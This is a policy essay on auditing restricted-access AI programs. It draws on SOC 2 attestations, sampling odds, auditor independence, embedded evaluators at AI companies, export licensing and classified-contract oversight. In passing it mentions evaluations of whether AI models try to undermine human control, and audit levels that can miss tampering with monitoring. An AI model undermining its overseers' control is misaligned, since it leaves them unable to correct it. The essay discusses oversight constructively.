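A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single day. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year, and lists each test with its result. If a company requires two people to approve every participant, a Type 1 examiner confirms that the rule exists and makes sense, while a Type 2 examiner also checks the files of participants admitted during the period for both approvals. Outsiders should therefore ask for a Type 2 report.

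Companies normally share SOC 2 reports only with customers who promise to keep them confidential. A SOC 3 report is a shorter version that anyone may read. It includes the managers' claim and the examiner's opinion but leaves out the tests and their results. The public might therefore see a clean opinion without learning that 2 of the 25 accounts in a sample lacked an approval.

An ordinary SOC 2 report on an AI company already covers a small part of what outsiders want to know. Under the security criteria, a company should authorize new users before giving them credentials and remove the credentials when the authorization ends. But a company could authorize only its friends and still get a clean opinion, as long as somebody signed each authorization.

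### An attestation for the invented program

For the invented program, with its 900 applications and 200 participants, the company could ask an examiner to test these claims about January to June:

| | The company's claim | The examiner's test |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Every participant met the published criteria before getting access | Draw participants' files, check the evidence for each criterion, and compare the approval date with the first use of the model |
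| Refusals | Every refused applicant failed at least one published criterion, and the company told them which | Draw refusal files and apply the criteria again without looking at the original decision |
| Monitoring | Staff investigated every alert within two days | Draw alerts from the monitoring system and follow each to a decision |
| Revocations | The company cut off every participant it found breaking the rules within one day | Compare the date of each finding with the last time the participant's access worked |

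The public version might read:

> From January 1 to June 30, the company applied its published criteria to the 900 applications it received, in all material respects. Its staff investigated alerts within two days, except in 3 of the 50 cases tested. It expelled two participants and ended their access the same day.

This paragraph names nobody, and it would tell outsiders more than Anthropic, OpenAI or the US government has published about any real program.

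However, an examiner could reasonably decide that one unqualified customer among 200 participants, an error rate of 0.5 percent, is not material, while a competitor that failed the same criterion would disagree. The company could avoid this problem by making a stricter claim, such as that it made no exceptions for existing customers, so that even one exception would be material.

The examiner also takes the criteria as given, so the company could get a clean opinion for consistently applying a bad criterion, such as a minimum annual spend. The examiner can confirm that 150 of the 200 participants are on a published coverage list, but not that the list is right. A clean opinion about 700 refusals also would not show whether the company was right to refuse any particular applicant.

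### What a sample of files can miss

Examiners rarely read every file. Suppose the examiner draws 60 of the 200 participants' files at random, and 5 of the 200 are flawed because the participants didn't meet the criteria. The chance that the sample misses a particular flawed file is 140 out of 200. If it misses that one, 139 of the remaining 199 files are outside the sample, so the chance that it also misses the next is 139 out of 199, and so on. The chance of missing all five is

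(140/200) × (139/199) × (138/198) × (137/197) × (136/196) ≈ 0.16.

| Flawed files among the 200 | Chance that a sample of 60 includes none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 8 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.6% |

An examiner who samples 60 of 200 files would probably detect widespread carelessness but miss a single approval granted as a favor. If all 60 files are in order, the examiner can be fairly confident that fewer than about nine of the 200 are flawed, but not that none is. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of five flawed files, the examiner would have to sample 90.

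Refusals are harder to check because there are more of them. If the company wrongly refused 5 of its 700 unsuccessful applicants, a random sample of 60 refusal files would miss all five about 64 percent of the time. Because there are only 200 participants, the examiner might do better to read every admission file and sample only the refusals. It could also read all the files where favoritism is most likely, such as those of existing customers who barely met the criteria.

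These figures assume that the examiner recognizes a flawed file. An application with a convincing forged certificate would pass unless the examiner contacted the certificate's supposed issuer. The company also must not know in advance which files the examiner will draw, or it could repair them first.

### Finding a participant who is not on the register

If the company gave a 201st organization access as a favor and never entered it in the register, no sample of the register, however large, would reveal this, because that organization would have no file.

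The examiner has to work in the other direction, starting from billing records, which show who pays, and access keys (the codes that let a customer's software use the model), which show who can connect. It then looks for each organization in the register. The results might look like this:

| Source | Organizations | On the register | Not on the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | 190 | 190 | 0 |
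| Active access keys | 206 | 200 | 6 |

The billing records don't identify the favored extra organization, because it uses free credits, as do ten legitimate participants. The keys lead to six organizations that need explaining. Five are contractors that help the company run the model, and the sixth is the favored one. The contractors deserve attention too, as the April intrusion into Mythos Preview showed.

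Keys aren't a complete record either. Participants in Glasswing could reach the model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so other companies held some of the relevant records. OpenAI's partners may use its cyber models on behalf of clients, who need no keys of their own. The examiner could find some of the remaining gaps by comparing the registered participants' total usage with the total the model's servers processed. The examiner should also run these searches itself or watch an engineer run them, because a company that hid a participant from its register could leave the same name out of a spreadsheet prepared for the audit.

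Refused applicants have no keys or bills, so the examiner has to check the refusal records in other ways. An online portal can give every application a serial number, so that gaps are visible. The examiner could also invite refused applicants to send in their receipts. If a receipt matches none of the 700 refusal files, the refusal records are incomplete.

### Who chooses and pays the examiner

All of these tests depend on an examiner willing to report bad news. In a SOC 2 examination, the company picks and pays its auditor, and can hire a different one next year.

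The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the existing system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

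Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. The false readings tended to be just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful in the new one, so the problem was mainly their incentives rather than their skill.

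The plants in the new system also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. The legal limits hadn't changed, so honest reports were enough to make some plants pollute less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat checks had the most effect. An AI company's decisions are also harder to recheck than smoke from a chimney, because two honest examiners could read the same 60 files and might disagree about whether a security team was good enough. Random assignment would also help less in a field with only a few qualified firms. Still, an industry fund could pay the examiner, and a second firm could repeat a fifth of the tests, without a new law.

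Anthropic has proposed something similar for evaluations of AI models. According to The Decoder, it wants to require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic doesn't appear to have suggested this for its own access program.

### The allegations against Delve

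A dispute in 2026 raised similar doubts about SOC 2 itself. In March, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for passing compliance audits, of faking them. The writer alleged that the company produced false evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them, and that the audit firms simply approved the results.

Some of the evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. *The Delve Scandal*, published by Captain Compliance, which also sells compliance services, describes an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports. The analysis reportedly found auditors' conclusions already written in the drafts. Inc. reported that Delve disputed the accusations and said the reports were similar because the industry uses standard templates. Templates could explain identical descriptions of common controls, but they would not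 easily explain test results written before anyone had run the tests.

Several customers announced they were moving to competitors, and Delve left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. These departures don't prove the allegations, and no court or regulator appears to have confirmed them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that if the certifications were flawed, the companies that relied on them could face legal trouble themselves.

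The short public version omits the tests, so if the allegations are true, a reader would have had little chance of noticing. An outsider who receives an attestation about a restricted-access program should at least be able to see which firm signed it, who chose that firm, how many files the firm read and where it got the list.

### AVERI's four assurance levels

AI companies need audits of much more than their customer lists. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) proposed a general scheme for such audits. It has four levels, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes these audits.

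| Level | Typical length | Main basis for the conclusion | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one AI system and the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Direct evidence, including logs, decision records and interviews | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
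| 3: high | Years | Full access and continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. In January, they thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year and thought the top two levels might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon.

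A Type 2 examination of the invented program would be closest to level 2, since the examiner relies on direct evidence but reads only some of the files. It would probably cost less than $1 million, because reading applications is much easier than testing a model for hidden abilities. Its greatest weakness is that auditors at level 2 assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Matching keys against the register would expose a clumsy attempt to hide a participant, but a company that also falsified its key records might succeed.

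The proposal's rules on independence get stricter at higher levels. From level 2, auditors would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they couldn't depend too heavily on one client. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, as happened in Gujarat.

### Offers to host evaluators

In September 2026, two AI companies offered to let outside evaluators work inside them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models behaved as intended. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat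 Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes AVERI and the testing nonprofit METR, replied six days later with an open letter. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent, control what they write, have no other significant business with the company, and receive no payment that depends on their findings.
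- The company hosts several organizations with different expertise and lets them disclose disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board.
- The company can't retaliate for unflattering conclusions, and funding continues even after them.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

Two of these conditions let the company protect customers' sensitive information, one by withholding it from the evaluators and the other by deleting it from their reports. The names of participants in a confidential program are also sensitive customer information, though the signatories may have been thinking of private documents and conversations. A company could therefore accept every condition in the letter and still withhold its register of participants.

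Anthropic announced its first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on the day the letter appeared. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI and is one of the partners that may use OpenAI's cyber models for clients, so it would be a poor choice to judge whether OpenAI selects its partners fairly.

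According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR had started to receive employee-like access at the company by October 15. Three weeks later, Anthropic published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR had kept the right to disclose the removals, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An examiner of a restricted-access program could likewise disclose that its public report leaves out names and say whether its conclusions depend on them.

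OpenAI's pilot, announced in November, is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks on site would not amount to employee-level access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more information. Transluce accepts no payment, will report which requests OpenAI declined, and can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These are good protections, but an examiner who had to ask OpenAI for each set of records would struggle to show that nothing was missing.

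Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that assessors couldn't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

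Evaluators who take no money from a company can still lose future access. Transluce will document the conditions of its work using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticized the standard for missing evaluators' recent jobs at AI companies and pending job offers. He also argued that it can't stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence evaluators. The Gujarat researchers removed this pressure by taking the choice of auditor away from the plants, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators.

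### Do any of these checks reach access decisions?

None of the existing arrangements appears to cover who gets into a restricted-access program. OpenAI's assessors are studying its models' behavior, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. For example, all four areas of study in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concern whether models try to undermine human control. METR's November report was about the pace of research.

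AVERI's proposal comes closer, because it includes deliberate misuse and information security among the risks auditors should examine. A level 2 auditor could examine how a company vets and monitors participants by reading decision records and reviewing past incidents. But unfair refusals and poor coverage of water companies fall outside the proposal's four risk categories.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If the final text let them see customer records, evaluators with legal powers could demand a register that a company would rather withhold. They would be less suited to checking selections that the government had helped to make. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, by which time the models in today's programs will be old.

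Anthropic could act sooner, since METR's staff already have employee-like access and Amodei wants evaluators to verify the company's commitments. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building such evaluations around specific claims that evaluators can confirm or refute. If Anthropic publicly claimed that every organization in its Cyber Verification Program had met the published requirements, an evaluator could test that claim. METR's expertise is in AI models rather than application files, so Anthropic might need to bring in an accounting firm to do the sampling. Anthropic would also have to open the register to whoever did the sampling.

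## Export licensing: confidential licenses under public rules

Governments have long used export licenses to control who may receive dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as radars and advanced chips. The United States normally keeps the names of sellers and buyers secret, but the rules are public, and Congress and its auditors have a legal right to see the files. By contrast, an evaluator at an AI company sees only what the company agrees to show.

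### How the US government decides

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. An American company that wants to sell a precision machine tool to a factory abroad, for example, may need a license from BIS. Two sources describe most of the process: *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, and *Export Controls* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

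1. The company finds the machine's code on a public control list. The code, destination, buyer and intended use determine whether the sale needs a license. Public review policies tell the company how likely BIS is to approve it. Another public list, the Entity List, names foreign organizations that generally need a license to receive American goods.
2. The company files a confidential application that describes the goods, the buyer and the intended use. BIS has nine days for a first review.
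3. BIS may refer the application to the Defense, Energy and State Departments. Each has 30 days to recommend approving it, denying it or returning it without action.
4. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to a more senior committee. BIS must settle the case or refer it to the president within 90 days, not counting certain delays, such as waiting for the applicant to answer questions.
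5. If BIS approves the sale, it can attach conditions, such as a ban on passing the technology to somebody else.
6. Officials may carry out an end-use check, before approval or after shipment, to confirm that the buyer is genuine and is using the goods as promised.

Several departments with different priorities can see the same file, so one official would find it hard to favor a friend. Most cases cause no dispute. In fiscal 2023, the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, equal to about 1.6 percent of the applications BIS processed that year, and 45 went on to the senior committee. Real disagreement was even rarer, since officials told GAO that they sometimes recommended denial only because a formal dispute would get them more information about the buyer.

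When BIS plans to refuse a license, the export regulations require it to send the company a written notice with as much of its reasoning as national security allows, and the company has 20 days to respond. If BIS still refuses, the company has little recourse in court, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. Applicants refused by OpenAI learn less about why, because its support staff can't explain the checks behind a decision.

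### Who may see a license

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which appears in the U.S. Code as *§ 4820. Enforcement*, requires BIS to withhold applications, licenses, decisions and the information behind them from the public. This applies even if somebody files a Freedom of Information Act request, unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing the information is in the national interest.

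| | What they can see | What they may pass on |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Rules, some totals, and penalties for violations | Anything |
| Congressional committees with jurisdiction | Any license information that the chair or the senior minority member requests | Confidential information only if the full committee finds that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest" |
| GAO | License information it needs for an audit | Confidential information only to Congress |

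The minority party's right to request files is valuable, because a chair from the president's party may not want to embarrass the administration.

The reasons for secrecy are mainly commercial. Under an earlier law, a requester named Lessner asked the Commerce Department for the names of license holders. According to the court opinion on Justia, the department refused because it had promised the companies confidentiality and because their names, combined with other available information, could have revealed facts useful to competitors.

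In November 2026, Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published license data on AI chips that Nvidia and AMD wanted to sell to China. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history. It cites Mast's own authority and doesn't mention a vote, although the act leaves the decision to publish confidential information to the full committee.

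Companies applied to export about 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about 26 percent, by May 11, but that isn't an approval rate because some of the other applications may still have been pending. International Business Times' *US Approved 880,000 AI Chips For China. Pentagon-Linked Firms On List* (2026) reported that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on a Pentagon list of businesses with alleged links to the Chinese military.

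The data made news because it named the buyers. From a total of 879,868 chips alone, outsiders would have learned how much BIS was approving, but not that it had approved sales to companies that another department considered a military concern. The way the data came out also matters to participants in an AI program, because a legislature that can demand a register may one day publish it.

### What the bureau publishes

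The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes an annual report to Congress. The table compares the *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* with the *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* and includes GAO's exact count of end-use checks for 2023. The 2025 figures for applications and processing time cover calendar year 2025.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | 37,943 | About 30,500 |
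| Approved | 32,365 (85%) | No total found |
| Returned without action | 4,998 (13%) | No total found |
| Denied | 580 (2%) | No total found |
| Average processing time | 38 days | 62 days |
| End-use checks | 1,509 | 1,840 |

In 2023, BIS approved 85 percent of applications if the returned ones count as failures, and 98 percent if they don't count at all. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that leaving out available data can skew these rates. An AI company could likewise make its refusal rate look small by returning weak applications as "incomplete".

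Approval rates can also differ depending on whether they are measured by the number of applications or by their value. In 2024, BIS released totals for Chinese companies on the Entity List after a request from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Export Compliance Daily (2024), a trade publication, reported that BIS had approved a majority of the applications for China-based companies. But in 2021, BIS approved $222 billion of the nearly $560 billion in applications it decided, or about 40 percent by value (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Neither rate includes exporters that expected a refusal and never applied.

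BIS also has some freedom to choose flattering numbers. In its 2025 report, it compared more than 2,100 licenses that the Biden administration had granted for companies on the Entity List with 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. The first figure covers a much longer period, and BIS did not give the number of applications for either period. The comparison would also leave out any license for a company that is only on the Pentagon's separate list.

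The reports can also be late. The law sets a deadline of December 31, according to FindLaw, but the 2025 report mentions an indictment from March 2026.

Outsiders have filled some of the gaps. The Semiconductor Industry Association collected data from dozens of members and found that certain chip licenses for allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. BIS's 62-day average covers all goods and the whole year, so both figures can be right. Export Compliance Daily (2025) checked STELA, BIS's online status portal, and found that some applications previously marked "Hold Without Action" had moved to other departments for review. A similar portal for AI access would expose applications that a company had quietly stopped processing.

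The end-use checks are the best public evidence that somebody looks at what buyers do with the goods. Of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, 1,786 took place after shipment and only 54 before BIS decided on a license. The checks covered 73 countries, and BIS officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 percent of them. Outsiders can't learn from BIS's summary how many of the checks found a problem.

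### The 2025 reporting law

In August 2025, President Trump signed the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). If Congress provides the money, the act requires the commerce secretary to send one House committee and one Senate committee a yearly report on the most sensitive license applications. For each application, the report must name the applicant and the end user, describe the item, estimate its value and give the decision. It must also include the date, place and result of end-use checks.

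The committees could already request all of this. The law mainly saves them from having to know what to ask for, which matters when the existence of an application is secret. But the secretary doesn't have to explain each decision, so a committee that suspects unfair treatment would still need to request the files.

The law also covers only buyers that are in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and on either the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users. Being on the Pentagon's list isn't enough to be covered, so the yearly report could leave out chip sales like those Mast revealed.

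The confidentiality rule exempts only the aggregate statistics, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish them. Exporters still worried about leaks. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quoted a warning that a company could sue after a leak, but "the damage at that point has already been done". The first report was due in August 2026. Mast published the chip data three months later, though the announcement doesn't connect the data to that report.

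### What auditors found in the files

GAO's 2025 audit found a problem that no outsider could have found in the totals. Defense Department officials said that BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses without consulting the department, after the Operating Committee had agreed to those conditions. They noticed only because they were looking up old licenses as precedents for new applications.

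BIS told GAO that it had removed conditions from five of the seven licenses. In three cases the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made, and in two they concerned items or uses that weren't part of the sale. BIS said it had imposed conditions on the other two. It cited a 2014 memo on standard conditions, but Defense officials said the two departments' leaders had agreed that the memo did not allow BIS to act alone. The removals may have been harmless, but Defense found the seven cases by chance, so there may have been more.

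BIS would count each of these licenses simply as an approval in its statistics. An AI company could likewise admit a participant on the condition that only ten named employees use the model, then drop the condition after the participant complains. An examiner would need to compare the conditions reviewers agreed on with those in the final contract.

GAO also found that the reviewing departments lacked easy access to some of BIS's reports on foreign buyers. Energy Department officials did not always know a report existed. Having several reviewers offers less protection if one of them controls what the others see.

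In another, more reassuring audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) judged BIS's handling of applications for exports to China adequate. Its auditors examined 76 of 17,801 approved licenses and found none that broke the rules, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. If they drew the sample at random, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 4 percent of all the approved licenses broke the rules, which could still mean nearly 700 licenses.

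### Britain's published refusals

Britain publishes more than the United States about where licensed goods go. *Strategic export controls* (UK government, 2026) breaks down quarterly licensing figures by destination without naming the exporters. An outsider can see that 622 of the standard licenses for permanent exports in 2025 were for China, second only to the 637 for the United States. Annual reports to Parliament have also counted refusals according to which published criterion the application failed.

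The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) reports that officials decided 10,921 applications for standard licenses in 2025, issuing 10,416, refusing 501 and revoking 4. Refusals averaged 304 a year from 2008 to 2024. The government attributes the recent increase mainly to a 2022 rule change that added China to the destinations with stricter controls on military use. Critics can use that explanation and the country figures to argue about the policy without knowing any company's name. However, breaking down small numbers could still identify an exporter.

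The British figures also show that an accurate total can mislead. The value of standard licenses fell from £143.0 billion in 2024 to £13.9 billion in 2025, although the number of decisions fell by only 4 percent. Exporters declare the values themselves, and some apply for far more than they expect to ship so that they don't exceed the license's limit. If AI companies reported each participant's planned number of users, participants would have a similar reason to exaggerate.

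### Secret evidence in the Saudi arms case

Outsiders can see from these figures that Britain licensed arms sales to Saudi Arabia, but not whether ministers had good reasons to approve them. The pressure group Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) took that question to court. Under the published criteria, the government would refuse a license if there was a clear risk that the buyer might use the goods in a serious violation of international humanitarian law. A Saudi-led coalition had been bombing Yemen since 2015, and UN experts and human rights groups had reported many strikes on civilians. CAAT argued that the government was ignoring its own rule.

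The government defended itself partly with secret evidence, which the judges heard in closed sessions without CAAT or its lawyers. Special advocates, lawyers with security clearance, represented CAAT's interests in those sessions. They could read the secret evidence, challenge it, and argue that the government should disclose more of it. But once they had seen it, they could not discuss it with CAAT, and they needed permission to communicate with the group about the case. If the government gave an innocent explanation for an air strike, the special advocates could not ask CAAT whether it knew a witness who could disprove it.

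The High Court ruled for the government in July 2017. It accepted that ministers had better information than the UN and campaign groups, some of it from the government's contacts with the Saudi military. The judges wrote that the secret evidence gave "valuable additional support" to their conclusion, a claim CAAT had no way to check.

In June 2019, the Court of Appeal ruled for CAAT on one of its grounds. It found that the government had "made no concluded assessments" of whether the coalition had broken the law in the past and had not tried to make any. The judges held that ministers could not rationally assess the risk of future violations without at least trying to assess past ones. They ordered the government to reconsider its decisions but did not cancel any licenses. During the reconsideration, the government stopped granting new licenses for arms that might be used in Yemen.

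Ministers resumed licensing in July 2020. They said that some past strikes might have been violations but that these were isolated incidents. They did not list the incidents. CAAT sued again, and in June 2023 the High Court ruled for the government, giving part of its reasoning in a secret judgment.

The public learned a good deal about the process, including that the Defence Ministry kept a database of alleged violations, known as the Tracker. An email disclosed in the first case showed that the head of the licensing office had told the responsible minister in early 2016 that "my gut tells me we should suspend" the exports. Most importantly, the Court of Appeal could announce, without revealing anything secret, that officials had skipped a necessary step. The public learned much less about whether officials' later assessments were right, because that depended on evidence about particular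 air strikes.

A court or other cleared reviewer could probably do the same for AI access. It could announce, for example, that a company had never checked its participants' security, without naming any of them. But British courts don't generally review a private company's choice of customers. CAAT could sue because it was challenging ministers' decisions, which those courts review for lawfulness and rationality. In the United States, the exemption from judicial review would be an obstacle to a similar challenge to a BIS decision.

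### Applying export rules to AI access

An AI developer could copy the public criteria with few changes. It could state in advance which kinds of organizations it expects to admit or refuse, and which it will consider case by case. It could also count refusals by criterion, as Britain has, and list returned applications separately so that nobody has to guess how to treat them.

End-use checks would take more work. In 2025, BIS made about six checks for every 100 applications it processed. If the invented program checked 6 percent of its 200 participants a year, it would make 12 visits. Inspectors could confirm that a participant exists, that only authorized staff have credentials, and that the security controls it promised are in place. The company should also publish the number of visits in which inspectors found a problem.

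But a visit would reveal little about what participants do with the model. A standard export license covers a described transaction, such as one machine for one factory, and an inspector can later check that the machine is still there. A restricted model has no such fixed use. A security firm could use the same account and much the same requests to test a client's network or break into a stranger's. To tell the two apart, a checker would need the model's logs and proof that the network's owner had agreed to the test.

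Britain's open licenses allow many shipments, generally without a limit on quantity. They are a closer match for AI access programs, which mostly grant open-ended permission of this kind. Britain issued only 247 of the main type in 2025, compared with 10,416 standard licenses.

Export officials have faced the same difficulty with AI chips, because a data center can rent out a chip's computing power to customers anywhere. A November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), restricts exports to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in countries such as China. Data centers must investigate their customers, including who owns them. OpenAI's partners may use its cyber models for unnamed clients, which raises a similar question about who benefits from access.

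AI developers can record every request and cut off a participant within seconds, whereas exporters can't switch off a machine tool in a foreign factory. The government's June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models banned all foreign users rather than licensing them individually.

Export licensing also does not show how to measure coverage. BIS assesses whether a buyer is too dangerous to supply, but does not check whether the organizations that most need the goods have them.

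## Classified contracts: cleared reviewers and protests by losing bidders

A company that loses a competition for a US government contract has much more recourse than an exporter denied a license, which can do little in court. The company can make the agency produce its evaluation of the bids and ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which both audits agencies and hears these disputes, to review it. This right extends to contracts that involve classified information, for which the government also vets the companies and relies on overseers cleared to see secrets.

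### How a company gets a clearance

Before a company can see classified information, a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it by stating that it needs the information for particular work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, then investigates the company. The company discloses its foreign owners, debts and income and signs an agreement to follow the government's security rules, and its senior managers undergo background checks. If a foreign investor could influence the company, DCSA may insist on a safeguard, such as American trustees who vote the investor's shares. A company that passes receives a facility clearance, which it may not use in its advertising.

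Sponsorship ties clearances to the government's own contracts. A city water company rarely has classified work, so it would have no sponsor, however important its network. An AI developer that accepted facility clearances as proof of trustworthiness would avoid a lot of vetting but would favor defense contractors.

After granting a clearance, DCSA reviews the facility's security periodically. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) gives the totals without naming any contractor. DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal 2025. It had 1,032 open vulnerabilities on record, which are weaknesses that somebody could exploit. It also documented 815 security violations that were open at some point that year, and had closed 576 of them by September. Contractors reported most of the violations themselves, typically after classified information had ended up on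 an unclassified computer system. A low number of violations could therefore mean that contractors are careful or that they aren't reporting their mistakes.

The agency is also far behind on its reviews. Defense Department guidance generally calls for one every 12 or 18 months. In fiscal 2023, DCSA was responsible for reviews at 9,611 facilities and completed 3,618, or 38 percent. Its officials told GAO that for each year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities. DCSA asked for hundreds more staff in 2023, but by September 2025 the department had not adopted any version of the plan. In August 2026, the department sent GAO a new plan, which includes basing the frequency of reviews on each facility's risk. If low-risk facilities can wait longer, the share of reviews done on time could rise even if DCSA did no more of them.

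DCSA had 479 people working on industrial security in 2025, or one for every 26 facilities. At that ratio, the invented AI program would have about eight people overseeing its 200 participants, and DCSA's record suggests that would be too few.

### Programs whose existence is secret

The Pentagon puts its most sensitive work into special access programs. A top-secret clearance isn't enough to learn about one, because each program approves people individually. The government does not acknowledge some of these programs, so the public can't ask about them.

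In section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, Congress requires the defense secretary to notify its defense committees of a new special access program and wait 30 days before starting it. The section also provides for two annual reports. One lists the total budget request for these programs, with a description, milestones and costs for each. The other justifies each new program and identifies any similar existing ones. However, according to a note in the code, the duty to submit these two reports ended on December 31, 2021, under a law that ended many reports to Congress. The note doesn't cover the duty to give notice of new programs.

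The secretary can withhold information from the reports, case by case, if including it would harm national security. Programs handled this way are called waived programs. The secretary must still give the missing information, and the reason for withholding it, to the chair and the senior minority member of each defense committee. There are six such committees and subcommittees under the law, so at most 12 members of Congress would know. They are busy politicians, and they can't ask an uncleared expert whether what they have heard makes sense.

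Even the 12 have trouble checking that the list of programs is complete. They can question a program they know about, but the Pentagon supplies both the list and the budget total they might use to check it.

Cleared auditors can look more closely, and other cleared auditors can check their work. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *External Peer Review of Naval Audit Service Special Access Program Audits* (2023) assessed the quality controls for the Navy's audits of its secret programs and gave a favorable opinion, apart from one deficiency. The public can read a summary of that opinion without learning which programs the Navy audited. An AI company could publish a similar review of whoever examines its register.

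### What the A-12's overseers missed

The Navy's A-12 was supposed to be a stealthy attack aircraft for carriers. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the development contract in 1988, with a ceiling price of about $4.8 billion, and the Pentagon ran it as a special access program. In April 1990, after a review of major aircraft programs, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the A-12 was on track. About five weeks later, the contractors told the Navy that the aircraft would be late, miss some performance targets and exceed the ceiling price by more than they could absorb. Cheney canceled it in January 1991.

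The Navy had meanwhile asked Chester Paul Beach, one of its senior lawyers, to investigate. Beach found that the warning signs had existed well before Cheney's testimony. The contractors' cost reports pointed to a large overrun, and the program manager had relied on the most optimistic of the Navy analysts' forecasts. An analyst in Cheney's own department had also predicted serious trouble, but the warning did not reach him. Beach mainly blamed a culture that discouraged people from passing on bad news, and did not think the Navy was unusual in this.

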